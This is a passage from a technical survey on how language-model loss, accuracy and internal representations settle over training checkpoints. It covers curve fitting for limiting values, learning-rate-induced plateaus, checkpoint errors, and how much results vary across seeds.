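The clearest case of the loss settling first comes from OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code. In *Representational drift in a code model*, Wilam (2026) followed 169 Python constructs, such as the keyword "for" and the function "len", across 35 checkpoints from 4.19 billion to 2.03 trillion training tokens, all at a constant learning rate. For each construct, Wilam measured how much more strongly each of the 147,456 MLP neurons responds when the word plays its grammatical role than when it appears elsewhere, such as in a comment. The top 5%, or 7,373 neurons, are the construct's carriers.

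Sixteen of the constructs have positions where grammar largely determines what comes next, such as the colon after "for x in y". Wilam tracked the loss at these positions in 24 series, one for each combination of construct, role and token. From 84 billion tokens (about 4% of the way through training) to the end of training, this loss was flat in 20 series and rose in four, while the model's overall loss kept falling.

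The carriers kept changing for all 169 constructs. To separate real change from noise, Wilam drew two sets of prompts, called twins, from the same design but with different surrounding code. Both sets come from one training run, so comparing them measures only the effect of prompt choice. At a single trained checkpoint, the twins' carrier sets overlap by about 84%, so a 16% difference between checkpoints could be noise. Near the end of training, the carriers changed by about 30 percentage points more than this noise level over 20,000 to 30,000 steps. Early in the flat period, the figure was 40 points, so the change had slowed but not stopped.

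Before analysing the checkpoints, Wilam predicted that most constructs would settle and set a rule for deciding when each one had. A construct would count as settled once at least 70% of its carriers were still carriers at a later checkpoint trained on 1.25 to 2 times as many tokens, provided the share stayed above 70% for the rest of the run. The rule was biased. Checkpoints close together share more carriers, and near the end of training only the closest comparisons are available, so 12 constructs appeared to settle at the same checkpoint.

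Wilam then required at least one checkpoint below the threshold before the crossing and two after it. The result also had to agree with a second version of the rule, which compares checkpoints a fixed number of steps apart. No construct met the corrected rule. Wilam made these changes after seeing the data, so this result wasn't preregistered, but it does contradict the prediction. To test the corrected rule, Wilam inserted artificial settling into the measured curves. The rule detected about 99% of abrupt cases and nearly all gradual ones up to 500 billion tokens. It detected no gradual settling at 1 trillion tokens or later, so some constructs could have been approaching a stable set late in the run.

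The carriers affect the model's output, and their effect grew during training. Removing the current set raised the loss at the 16 constructs' positions by more than removing a random set did. The median difference was 0.06 nats at 4.19 billion tokens, 0.25 at 84 billion and 0.40 at the end of training. Only 14% of the carriers identified at 84 billion tokens were still carriers at the end. Removing that older set from the final model raised the loss by 0.14 nats more than removing a random set, with a 95% interval of −0.01 to 0.42, so Wilam could not distinguish the two.

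The curvature argument suggests that many sets of neurons can do the same job and that training moves between them without raising the loss much. Wilam ranks this as the best supported of five candidate causes of the change. Of the neurons that left a construct's set, 57% later returned, while only 17% of similar neurons outside the set at the time later entered it. This suggests that a construct's neurons come from a stable pool. Pure random drift fits less well, because the change kept slowing even at a constant learning rate, and it was no slower for common constructs, although one theory of drift predicts that it would be.

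This result comes from one run of one model. The loss at these positions may not have reached its limit, since 7 of 23 series ended clearly lower on a training branch where the learning rate fell, although the data changed at the same time. Wilam cites related work by Yao and colleagues (2026), who found that accuracy on subject-verb agreement in Pythia settled by step 2,000, while the responsible attention heads kept changing in all ten seeds of the 410M model.

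### Accuracy that falls along with the loss

Accuracy on a particular task can also fall while the loss improves. This happens in Pythia models on the name task from the circuit study by Tigges and colleagues, where the model must end a sentence with whichever of two names has appeared only once. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) measured how often a model prefers the correct name to the repeated one. Pythia-160M started near 50%, fell to 31.7% at step 2,000 and later rose close to 100%. On the scale of F, the early drop was more than a third of the total change, in the wrong direction. Meanwhile, the model's loss on a sample of ordinary text fell steadily, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000.

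Accuracy also fell below 50% in all nine other tested runs of the 160M model, with an average low of 27.7%. These runs varied the seed, the data order or the initial weights, so the dip comes from the training recipe rather than from chance in one run.

Dahiya and Blondin trace the dip to two mechanisms that develop at different times. Early in training, a group of attention heads copies the repeated name towards the output. Replacing these heads' outputs at step 2,000 with averages from prompts without a repeated name shifted the model's preference towards the correct name. Another head, which lowers the repeated name's score in the finished model, was almost inactive at step 2,000 and gave less than 1% of its attention to the second mention of the name. Copying this head's final weights into the step 2,000 model raised accuracy to 68.7%. It also closed 35% of the gap to the finished model's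 average preference at 160M, 68% at 410M and 41% at 1B.

A single head's attention can settle well before its effect on the output does. At step 3,000, the suppressing head's attention to the repeated name had reached 0.849, which is 91% of its final value of 0.934, but its direct effect on that name's score was only 22% of its final value.

The average loss doesn't show any of this because such sentences make up a tiny part of ordinary text. A fair comparison would use the loss on the task itself, as Wilam did for Python constructs.

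### Fine-tuning changes behaviour before representations

Fine-tuning gives a cleaner test of why structure lags, because the model starts with the structure already in place. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on an artificial grammar in which each symbol can expand in several equivalent ways, then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of these expansions, such as three out of six.

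The models soon stopped generating the deleted expansions. To test whether the models still represented their meaning, the researchers swapped a permitted expansion in the input for a deleted one with the same meaning and compared the activations. The activations stayed almost identical until training had continued for orders of magnitude more steps. During that time, the models could also still use deleted expansions in the input to predict what came next. In the original training, by contrast, the models learned to generate each level of the grammar as they developed an internal representation of it.

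Luo and colleagues argue that the change in generation and the change in representations have different causes. With Adam, each step moves a weight by about the learning rate η. If the steps all point the same way, the weight moves ηt in t steps, but if they fluctuate at random, it moves only about η√t. Covering a distance D therefore takes D/η steps in the first case and (D/η)² in the second. Halving the learning rate should double the time for a change driven by a consistent gradient and quadruple the time for one driven by noise. Across three learning rates and three seeds, the change in generation matched the prediction for a consistent gradient, and the change in representations matched the prediction for noise.

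They also changed the loss so that it stopped lowering the probability of expansions that were already unlikely enough. Generation then levelled off, but the representations decayed on the same schedule. A pull towards the original weights could prevent the decay without affecting the early change in behaviour. Together, these interventions are stronger evidence that noise caused the decay than anything available for the code model, where Wilam could only observe a finished run.

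The order was the same in a model trained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. It largely stopped producing French well before step 100, but its representations of French deteriorated only later. The model recovered its French immediately if French text returned to the training data before that deterioration, but relearned it much less easily afterwards. The same happened with English and Turkish, but larger code models showed a similar separation only in limited cases.

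Random drift of this kind may have no limit. If a measure's distance from its starting value grows as √t, the fraction of its total change completed by a given time is undefined, and "lag" can only mean that the measure keeps changing after the loss has stopped changing.

### Which measures lead and which lag

Internal structure most often settles first when researchers measure whether some information is present, and when they compare it with accuracy or the loss on new examples. Probes can detect number agreement or a map of cities before the model answers questions about them well. Measures of exactly how a network does something tend to settle later. These include distances in weight space, which neurons are involved and, for the persistent features found by Stecher and colleagues, the features' directions.

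Whole-layer geometry does not consistently settle before or after the loss. In Park's models, the coarse layout seemed to settle first. In Pythia-160M, the loss had fallen from about 10.8 to 2.68 by step 10,000, which is more than 90% of its total change even if it eventually reached 2. Diehl Martinez and colleagues found a CKA of about 0.5 at 20% of training, nearly three times as many steps. Since CKA cannot start below zero, it had completed at most about half of its change by then. CKA can therefore lag behind the loss, even though it mainly reflects the largest directions.

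Tracing only the final heads back through training can also make structure seem to settle earlier than it did, because it misses heads that did not last. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) studied induction heads in Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE models with about a billion parameters. Most of the heads in the final circuit had appeared within about 1% of training, but searching each checkpoint afresh revealed other heads that were strong early and later dropped out. In OLMoE, the two most selective heads at the time the circuit formed had scores of 165 and 156, which fell to 3 and 1 by the end of training. Attention sinks, which are heads that direct most of their attention to the first token, were more stable. Their number in Pythia grew from 7 to 63, and none stopped being a sink.

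## Estimating a limiting value from many checkpoints

The formula for F, the fraction of its total change that a measure has completed, needs a limiting value, m∞. Researchers estimate it by fitting a curve to the checkpoints they have and extending it. The usual choice is a power law plus a constant:

m(n) = m∞ + A n^−E

Here n is the training step, A sets the size and direction of the change still to come, and the positive exponent E sets how quickly that change shrinks. With E = 0.5, the remaining change halves each time the number of steps quadruples. This form comes from scaling laws, so much of the practical experience with fitting it is with losses, but the same fitting problems arise with structural measures.

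### The procedure

1. Save checkpoints evenly in log steps, so that each comes at the same multiple of the one before, such as 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000.
2. Compute the measure at every checkpoint on the same held-out inputs, which the network never trains on.
3. Leave out the earliest checkpoints and find the values of m∞, A and E that best fit the rest.
4. Repeat the fit over different windows of training. The limit should hardly move.
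5. Fit the curve again without the last few checkpoints and compare its predictions with the actual readings there.

Log spacing matters because the remaining change in a power law shrinks by the same proportion with every doubling of steps. After step 512, Pythia has 143 checkpoints spaced 1,000 steps apart. Of these, 72 fall within the last doubling, so an unweighted fit would mostly describe that stretch. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, handled the same problem in learning curves by weighting each reading in inverse proportion to its training step, so that equal intervals of log steps counted equally. They also recommend dropping at least the first 1/64 of training, which didn't follow the later trend.

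The fitting method can also affect the estimate. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, refitted scaling laws to three sets of models and often got different results from different starting guesses for the constants. The simpler curve here can be fitted without starting guesses. For any fixed E, the equation is linear in m∞ and A, so ordinary least squares finds the best pair exactly, and a researcher can try several hundred values of E and keep the one that fits best.

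A common shortcut is to take logarithms and fit a straight line, but this exaggerates errors in small values, as Li and colleagues warn. It also requires guessing the limit first, and fails for any reading on the wrong side of the guess. Only 28 of the 51 scaling-law papers they surveyed describe how the curves were fitted, and most don't report any meaningful test of the result.

### Three readings

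Three readings are enough to determine the three constants. If the steps are evenly spaced in log terms, the distance to the limit shrinks by the same factor from the first reading to the second as from the second to the third. So (m₂ − m∞)² = (m₁ − m∞)(m₃ − m∞), which gives

m∞ = (m₁m₃ − m₂²) / (m₁ + m₃ − 2m₂)

Suppose a measure equals 0.50, 0.70 and 0.80 at steps 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000. The numerator is 0.40 − 0.49 = −0.09 and the denominator is 1.30 − 1.40 = −0.10, so the limit is 0.90. The distance to the limit halves with each quadrupling of steps, from 0.40 to 0.20 to 0.10, so E is 0.5 and the curve predicts 0.85 at step 64,000.

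A small error in the last reading changes the limit a good deal:

| Reading at step 16,000 | Limit | E | Prediction for step 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.43 | 0.87 |

If the last reading is 0.89, the formula gives a limit of 4.5, which is impossible because the score cannot exceed 1. At 0.90 the formula divides by zero, because a measure that rises by the same amount each time the number of steps quadruples has no limit.

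### What more checkpoints fix

More checkpoints reduce random error. If each of the three readings has an independent error of about 0.01, the error in the estimated limit is about 0.06. Averaging 100 readings around each of the three steps would cut that error to about 0.006.

This only works if the errors are independent, and neighbouring checkpoints often share them. If each error has a correlation of 0.9 with the next, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further checkpoint, 100 readings are equivalent to only about five independent ones. However, an error that all the readings share has little effect. Adding 0.01 to all three readings in the example raises the limit by only 0.01. This is one reason to use the same inputs at every checkpoint, since an unrepresentative sample then tends to shift the whole curve. Drawing new inputs each time would make the sampling errors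 independent, and the formula magnifies independent errors.

More checkpoints also can't make up for a run that is too short. The next table shows how far a small error in the last of three readings moves the estimated limit, as a multiple of that error.

| E | Readings at 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 | Readings at 1,000, 16,000 and 256,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 1.8 times |
| 0.1 | 60 times | 17 times |
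| 0.05 | 220 times | 60 times |

The slower the change, the longer the run has to be. At an exponent of 0.1, even the longer run magnifies the error 17-fold.

The harder problem is that the curve may have the wrong form. Suppose the measure's true limit is 1.00, and its distance from that limit is the sum of two power laws, a fast one with an exponent of 0.55 and a slow one with an exponent of 0.076. With suitable coefficients, this curve also passes through 0.50, 0.70 and 0.80. The two curves differ by less than 0.001 between steps 1,000 and 16,000, so saving more checkpoints there would not reveal the mistake. A test at step 64,000 would not reveal it either, because the simpler curve predicts 0.850 and the other predicts 0.853, even though their limits are 0.90 and 1.00. A correct curve must predict later checkpoints, but success at this mainly supports extrapolation over a similar distance.

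Checkpoint spacing causes another problem when a measure is computed from differences between checkpoints. *Mode Dynamics* (2026) breaks down the weight changes of a small network into a few leading directions. When checkpoints were taken every 200 training steps instead of every 100, the average squared cosine between the new directions and the original ones was 0.850. At a spacing of 1,000 steps, it fell to 0.527. With log-spaced checkpoints, the gaps widen during training, so a trend in such a measure could come from the widening gaps. Measures computed from one checkpoint at a time avoid this problem.

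### A task with a known answer

Farrugia-Roberts applied many of these ideas to a task where theory gives the ideal internal representation. The data are ten-symbol sequences from mess3, a hidden Markov model that moves at random among three hidden states and emits one of three symbols at each move.

The best possible predictor tracks a belief, which is the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. For example, suppose all three states are equally likely beforehand, and the symbol A has a probability of 0.85 under the first state and 0.075 under each of the others. After an A, the belief is (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). Each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state. For mess3, the possible beliefs form a fractal. Shai and colleagues showed in 2024 that transformers trained on such data encode these beliefs linearly in their final layer.

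Farrugia-Roberts trained 16 transformers with four layers and about 142,000 parameters each. Every run lasted 10 million steps, ten times as long as in the earlier work, with 64 newly generated sequences per step and a constant learning rate of 0.01. He recorded two quantities at each of the first 1,000 steps and about 100 times per tenfold increase after that:

- Excess loss, which is the loss on 1,024 held-out sequences minus the loss of the ideal predictor on the same sequences.
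- Probe error, which is the average squared error of a linear probe that reads the belief from the final layer, also on 1,024 sequences kept out of the probe's training.

Both fell roughly as power laws, and the fractal became sharper in plots of the beliefs the probe recovered. The connection between the two is only a correlation, as he acknowledges, because he didn't alter the representation to see whether the predictions changed.

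Excess loss sometimes fell slightly below zero because a network can beat the ideal predictor on a sample of 1,024 sequences, though not on average. Negative values have no logarithm, so they would disrupt a fit to log excess loss at the late steps, which matter most for estimating a limit. In this task, a researcher could avoid the problem by computing the exact average loss over all possible sequences, since three symbols and ten positions allow only 59,049.

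He also trained one more transformer for 100 million steps. After 10 million steps, its probe error stopped falling, rose again and then seemed to begin levelling off. Nothing in the first 10 million steps of the same recipe had suggested this would happen. Extending a power law from the 16 shorter runs down to zero error would therefore have given the wrong answer for this network. It is unclear whether the error in the other 16 would also have risen with longer training.

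### A limit near the ideal

One explanation is that the network was approaching a limit, but the limit wasn't the ideal representation. Earlier work by others had shown that a transformer of finite size cannot express the exact beliefs. Farrugia-Roberts therefore supposes that the activations γ(n) approach a representation α that the network can realise, with a squared distance of A n^−E. The ideal representation β is a short distance away, at α + δ. The squared error against the ideal is then

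‖β − γ(n)‖² = A n^−E − 2(γ(n) − α)·δ + ‖δ‖²

Early in training, the first term is much larger than the others, and the error appears to fall towards zero as a power law. Eventually only ‖δ‖² remains. In between, the middle term determines how the error changes. If the network approaches α from the side where β lies, it comes close to β, passes it and moves away again.

In one dimension, let α be at 0 and β at 0.1, and let the network's squared distance from α be 1/n.

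| Step | Distance from the realisable limit | Squared error against the ideal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.047 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.0047 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.0081 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.0098 |

The network gets closer to its own limit at every step, while its error against the ideal falls to zero and then rises towards 0.01. With more dimensions, the network would usually pass near the ideal without reaching it. Applying the three-reading formula to the errors at steps 1, 4 and 16 gives a limit of −0.014, but a squared error can't be negative. The standard curve fails here because the middle term of the expanded squared error shrinks with half the exponent of the first.

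Farrugia-Roberts devised this model at about 50 million steps, after the error had turned back, and used it to predict the approximate plateau before it appeared. This prediction is evidence for the model, although it was only qualitative. When he assumed that the angle between γ(n) − α and δ stays constant and fitted the remaining constants, the model did not match the measured curve. He calls the model illustrative and suggests that the approach to α may not be a strict power law. He also notes that excess loss and probe error each seem to pass through several regimes with different exponents. He firmly claims that both improve smoothly, roughly as a power law, for about the first 30 million steps.

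The plateau could also come from training noise. At a constant learning rate, random variation between batches keeps moving the weights, which can stop a measure from improving before the network reaches its best possible representation. In the simplest case, halving the learning rate halves the squared error at which the measure levels off. Continuing the run at a lower learning rate would show whether the plateau moves. This noise would not by itself explain why the error rose first.

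In language models, too, some measures reverse direction during training. The category share in Pythia-160M, for example, fell and then partly recovered. A falling power law stays above its limit, so fitting one to the decline would have given a limit below the low point, far from the share's final value.

### Plateaus made by the learning rate

As in the earlier settling-only example, a falling learning rate can produce a plateau by itself. Suppose a measure grows in proportion to the area under the learning-rate curve so far. At a constant learning rate, it would never level off. If the learning rate falls linearly to zero over the run, the last tenth of the run adds only 1% to the area, so the measure appears to have settled.

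A curve fit does not reveal the mistake. Scaled to end at 1.00, this measure is 0.44 a quarter of the way through the run and 0.75 halfway. The three-reading formula gives a limit of 2.0 from these values. In a run twice as long with a stretched schedule, the measure would end at 2.0 on the same scale, and the formula would give a limit of 4.0.

This isn't merely hypothetical, since the amount of change between neighbouring Pythia checkpoints roughly follows the learning-rate schedule. For the loss, researchers have measured the effect directly. Tissue and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, describe the loss at step s as

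L(s) = L₀ + A S₁^−α − C S₂

where S₁ is the area under the learning-rate curve up to step s, S₂ measures how much the learning rate has fallen, and L₀, A, C and α are constants. The second term is a power law, and the third is the additional drop that comes from lowering the learning rate. After fitting one or two training curves, they could accurately predict the loss under other schedules.

*Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) uses the same idea for models that handle images and text. It fits a law at a constant learning rate and then subtracts a term proportional to S₂ = Σ mᵢ, where

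mᵢ = 0.996 mᵢ₋₁ + (θᵢ₋₁ − θᵢ)

and θ is the learning rate as a fraction of its peak. Counting i in training steps, a sudden cut from 1 to 0.1 adds 0.9 to the sum at first, then slightly less at each later step, for a total of 225. About 63% of that arrives within 250 steps. The loss therefore drops for several hundred steps and then levels off, even though nothing about the underlying power law has changed. *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules* (2025) disagrees about the details and reports better predictions when the effect of a cut fades as a power law instead of exponentially.

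These formulas describe losses, and a structural measure may respond differently to the same cut in learning rate. In OLMo-2-1B, Abrahao found a category share of 0.108 at the end of main training and 0.104 in the version released after the final learning-rate cut. He treats this as a first indication that the cut reduces category structure, but the difference is small and comes from one model.

The safest way to avoid the problem is to estimate the limit from a run with a constant learning rate, as in the hidden Markov experiment. The alternative is to train several runs of different lengths, each with its own complete schedule, and fit the curve to their final checkpoints. Hilton and colleagues acknowledge that this can be necessary, but it required too much compute for them. They instead used checkpoints from single runs, chose a schedule that worked well at many lengths, and warn that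 their exponents are uncertain as a result.

### One run, several possible limits

In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.61-billion-parameter language model on 400 billion tokens and published a checkpoint for every 100 steps. They fitted power laws with no constant term to two losses as functions of the number of training tokens, leaving out the first 5 billion.

| Loss | Fitted curve | Share of variation explained (R²) |
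|---|---|---|
| Training loss, averaged over 2,000 steps | 3.53 T^−0.057 | 0.71 |
| Loss on a fixed held-out set | 3.44 T^−0.050 | 0.93 |

Training loss is a poor basis for a fit because each batch contains a different mixture of web pages, code and mathematics. The held-out loss fell from 2.65 at 150 billion tokens to 2.61 at 250 billion and 2.58 at the end, but the average training loss at the same points was 2.56, 2.66 and 2.60, which might suggest that the model had stopped improving. Donaghy and colleagues use only the held-out loss for claims about convergence.

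The fitted curve has an R² of 0.93, but its errors follow a pattern. The held-out loss is about 0.02 above the curve at 10 billion tokens, 0.05 below it at 50 billion and 0.03 above it at the end. A curve with a limit above zero would produce this bend, but Donaghy and colleagues report that they could not identify such a limit from their data, and applying the three-reading formula to their held-out losses shows why.

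| Tokens (billions) | Held-out losses | Limit | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 50, 250 | 3.09, 2.78, 2.61 | 2.40 | 0.37 |
| 50, 100, 200 | 2.78, 2.70, 2.63 | 2.14 | 0.19 |
| 100, 200, 400 | 2.70, 2.63, 2.58 | 2.46 | 0.49 |

The estimated limit changes by 0.3 depending on the window, although the loss fell by only 0.12 over the last 300 billion tokens. Rounding also affects the estimate, since the middle loss in the last row could be anything from 2.625 to 2.635, which alone allows limits from 2.51 down to 2.28. The learning rate also fell to a tenth of its peak during the run, and the batch size doubled for the last tenth, so training conditions weren't quite the same across the three windows.

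A change in the exponent can compensate for a change in the limit. A decline towards 2.46 matches all three losses in the last row exactly, but a much slower decline towards zero, with an exponent of 0.033, comes within 0.01 of each of them. An exponent reported without a limit therefore depends on an unstated assumption about the limit.

Hilton and colleagues found that exponents change during training even when noise is low. In their simplest task, a network earned rewards for labelling handwritten digits, and they had enough compute to run 20 seeds. They fitted early, middle and late periods separately, each covering an eightfold increase in training. The exponent for the amount of training was significantly lower in the first two periods than in the last, particularly when the learning algorithm credited each reward to only the most recent actions.

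Smoothing can add to the problem. At 5 billion tokens, where Donaghy and colleagues begin their fit, OPEN-1B had trained for only about 1,480 steps. An average over the previous 2,000 steps would include the start of training, and even an average centred on that point would reach back to about step 480. Smoothing therefore brings back some of the early data they meant to exclude, which makes the fitted decline look steeper. It may also explain part of the difference in R², which they attribute to the changing data mixture.

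Smoothing over a fixed distance in log steps is much safer. If the curve is a power law plus a constant, this smoothing rescales the coefficient A but leaves the exponent and the limit unchanged. Farrugia-Roberts smoothed his main plots this way, with a window of 0.05 in log10 steps, and also published the unsmoothed readings.

Some measures of OPEN-1B also level off before the learning rate gets low. The overall norm of its input embeddings stopped growing at about 250 billion tokens, when the learning rate was still about 38% of its peak, so the learning-rate schedule is unlikely to be the only cause of the plateau. But the embeddings may have kept changing after that point, since vectors can change direction without changing length.

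### Checkpoints that are all the same

A loading error can produce the most convincing plateau. In Abrahao's study, the eight Pythia-2.8B checkpoints were identical because his program requested each one by its version label but received the final weights every time, without an error message. Fitting a curve to such data gives A = 0, a limit equal to the final value, and zero fitting error.

A partial failure is harder to notice. In the worked example, suppose the program loads the weights from step 64,000 instead of those from step 16,000. The readings become 0.50, 0.70 and 0.85, which still look like a normal learning curve, but the estimated limit rises from 0.90 to 1.30.

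For OLMo-2, Abrahao downloaded each checkpoint into its own directory and computed a fingerprint of its weights, a short code that almost certainly changes if any weight changes. All 14 fingerprints were distinct. He had extracted the other Pythia data before he added fingerprinting, and checked only that their curves were not flat. That check would catch a complete failure like the one in Pythia-2.8B, but could miss a single duplicated checkpoint.

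Distinct fingerprints also can't show that each checkpoint has the right step number, since two swapped checkpoints would still have distinct fingerprints. OPEN-1B allows a stronger check because its software gives exactly the same result on different kinds of hardware. Anyone can replay a training step from a published checkpoint and compare the result with the published record, bit for bit.

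## How much runs differ when only the seed changes

A limiting value fitted to one run describes only that run, no matter how many checkpoints the fit uses. The number of runs needed to support a claim about the training recipe depends on where the variation comes from.

### Run effects and checkpoint noise

A reading from run s at checkpoint k has three parts:

m(s, k) = μ + r(s) + e(s, k)

Here μ is the average over all the runs that the recipe could produce. The run effect r(s) shifts run s above or below that average by the same amount at every checkpoint. The checkpoint noise e(s, k) changes from one checkpoint to the next. The formula assumes that the measure has no trend over these checkpoints, or that any trend has already been removed.

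With S runs and K independent checkpoints from each, the standard error of the overall average, which is its typical distance from μ, is

SE = √(σ_r²/S + σ_e²/(S K))

where σ_r and σ_e are the standard deviations of the run effect and the checkpoint noise. Extra checkpoints shrink only the second term. Suppose σ_r is 0.03 and σ_e is 0.02:

| Runs | Checkpoints per run | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
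| 1 | 1 | 0.036 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.030 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.018 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.011 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.010 |

Ten readings, one from each of ten runs, are much more informative than a hundred readings from one run. Readings from a single run also don't show how much runs differ. They scatter by only 0.02, so a researcher who treated them as a sample from the recipe would report a standard error of 0.02/√100 = 0.002, which is 15 times too small. Reducing the true standard error to 0.005 would take 52 runs with one checkpoint each, or at least 36 runs no matter how many checkpoints each run has.

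Separating the variation between runs (σ_r²) from the variation between checkpoints within a run (σ_e²) takes at least two runs with several checkpoints each. The scatter within runs estimates σ_e². The variance of the runs' averages, each taken over K checkpoints, estimates σ_r² + σ_e²/K, so subtracting the estimate of σ_e²/K gives an estimate of σ_r².

### A grammar effect that changes sign

In *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) trained language models briefly on artificial sequences, mainly interleaved brackets, before the usual training on text. Earlier work had reported that this helps because it teaches the model something about grammar. They tested the models' grammar with BLiMP, a benchmark that checks whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical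 one.

They ran most settings once, but used three seeds for a 3-billion-parameter model on one data mixture, training it with and without the brackets for each seed. Each seed changed both the initial weights and the data order. For each seed, they averaged the effect of the brackets over six checkpoints from the second half of training. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the standard t formula to these three values.

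| Effect of the brackets | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean and 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten general benchmarks (points) | +1.9 | +1.9 | +1.7 | +1.8 (1.5 to 2.1) |
| Grammar (points) | −0.3 | +0.1 | +0.9 | +0.2 (−1.3 to 1.8) |
| Loss on texts that repeat a list of nouns (nats) | −0.073 | +0.014 | −0.040 | −0.033 (−0.14 to 0.08) |

The general benefit is consistent across seeds. The effect on grammar changes sign, but noise between checkpoints is enough to explain this, so it doesn't show that the brackets help some runs and hurt others. Within a single run, the grammar effect varied between checkpoints with a standard deviation of 1.0 to 1.9 points. If the six checkpoints are independent, their average has a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, about the same as the standard deviation across the three seeds' averages.

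For the texts with repeated nouns, by contrast, the standard deviation between seeds is 0.044 nats, while checkpoint noise in each run's average is only about 0.013, which suggests a lasting run effect. More checkpoints would help to estimate the grammar effect more precisely, but the loss on repeated nouns needs more runs. If errors at neighbouring checkpoints are positively correlated, the noise is larger than estimated here, which would weaken the case for a run effect on the nouns but not the conclusion about grammar.

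Yamaguchi and colleagues also compared the effect at the last checkpoint with the six-checkpoint average in 12 combinations of model size and data mixture. The sign of the grammar effect differed in six of them, while the sign of the effect on general benchmarks never did. In one case, the last checkpoint showed a grammar gain of 2.93 points and the average showed a loss of 0.28.

### Few runs say little about the spread

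A standard deviation over three seeds is a very imprecise estimate of the true spread, yet papers often report one as evidence that a result is stable. If run effects are normally distributed, the true standard deviation lies within the following multiples of the estimate, with 95% confidence. The last column gives the margin of error on the mean, in units of the estimated standard deviation.

| Runs | 95% interval for the standard deviation | Margin on the mean |
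|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 times the estimate | ±2.5 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 times | ±1.2 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.83 times | ±0.72 |
| 25 | 0.78 to 1.39 times | ±0.41 |
| 100 | 0.88 to 1.16 times | ±0.20 |

If three runs give an estimated spread of 0.01, the true spread could plausibly be 0.005 or 0.06. Even with ten runs per recipe, one recipe's estimated spread has to be about twice the other's for a standard test to distinguish them.

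Comparing averages is easier but still takes many runs. A researcher needs about 17 runs of each recipe to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one standard deviation between their averages, and about 64 of each if the difference is half a standard deviation.

### Resampling runs and test examples

Measurements also depend on the test inputs. Researchers usually use the same inputs for every run, so if those inputs are unrepresentative, adding runs won't average out the error.

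Sellam and colleagues devised a method called the Multi-Bootstrap to account for both runs and inputs, and applied it to the 25 MultiBERTs. It works as follows:

1. Draw 25 runs at random from the 25 available, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Draw as many test examples as there are in the test set, also with replacement.
3. Score each drawn run on the drawn examples and average the scores.
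4. Repeat this many times (they used 1,000). The spread of the averages estimates the uncertainty of the original average.

Their example is gender bias in working out what a pronoun refers to. They trained small classifiers on the frozen activations of each BERT run, so the scores depend on what those activations contain. The bias score is the correlation, across 60 occupations, between the classifier's gender preferences and US employment statistics. Accuracy hardly varied between runs, at 62.6% plus or minus 1.2 points, but the bias score ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. Some of that range came from training the classifiers, which they repeated five times per run, but the pretraining seed also contributed a lot. A run with typical accuracy can therefore be very unusual in some other property of its activations.

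They then continued training each of the 25 runs for 50,000 steps on text with randomly swapped gendered pronouns. The average bias score fell from 0.423 to 0.261 (p = 0.001). Because they compared each run with its own altered copy, using the same draws for both, most of the lasting difference between runs cancelled out. Such pairing is the least compute-intensive way to get a precise comparison from a few runs.

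The 25 new runs trained from scratch on the altered text could not be paired with the runs that had continued training. Their average bias score was 0.192, against 0.256 for the continued runs, and the p-value for the difference was 0.132. Resampling only the runs and treating the 60 occupations as fixed lowered the p-value to 0.005, so ignoring the choice of occupations would have made an inconclusive result look strong.

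The method needs a reasonable number of runs. Its mathematical guarantee applies as the numbers of runs and examples both grow. Resampling S runs multiplies their estimated contribution to the standard error by √((S − 1)/S), so the estimate is 5% too small with ten runs and 18% too small with three.

### Forty-five pairs but ten runs

Agreement between runs is measured in pairs, so ten runs give 45 similarity scores. These scores are not independent, because each run appears in nine of them, and one unusual run can lower a fifth of the scores.

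A simple model of the similarity between runs i and j is

similarity(i, j) = μ + a(i) + a(j) + e(i, j)

where a(i) is how much run i tends to resemble the others, and e(i, j) is whatever is peculiar to the pair. Suppose a(i) has a standard deviation of 0.03 and e(i, j) is negligible. One score then has a standard deviation of 0.042, and dividing by √45 gives a standard error of 0.006 for the average. The correct value is 2 × 0.03/√10 = 0.019, three times larger.

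The remedy is to resample runs, as in the Multi-Bootstrap, and recompute the average similarity over pairs each time. Sellam and colleagues resampled scores that belong to single runs. With similarity scores, pairs made of the same run drawn twice have to be left out, because a run's similarity to itself is 1. In a resample of ten runs, these make up a tenth of the pairs on average, and including them would raise an average similarity of 0.60 to 0.64.

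Comparing every run with one chosen run is less reliable than comparing all pairs. If the chosen run is unusual, all nine comparisons shift together, so the shift can't be detected from the scatter among them. In the model above, the standard error of the average over these nine comparisons is about 1.7 times that of the average over all 45 pairs.

### Ten seeds at five sizes

PolyPythias, the largest public set of repeated language-model runs with dense checkpoints, has ten runs each at 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. All the runs use the same text and settings, but the seed changes the initial weights and the contents of each batch. The software shuffles whole documents before cutting them into sequences, so the seed affects where the text is cut as well as its order.

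van der Wal and colleagues gave the models multiple-choice questions at a series of checkpoints and measured how often two runs chose the same answer. They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (a − c)/(1 − c)

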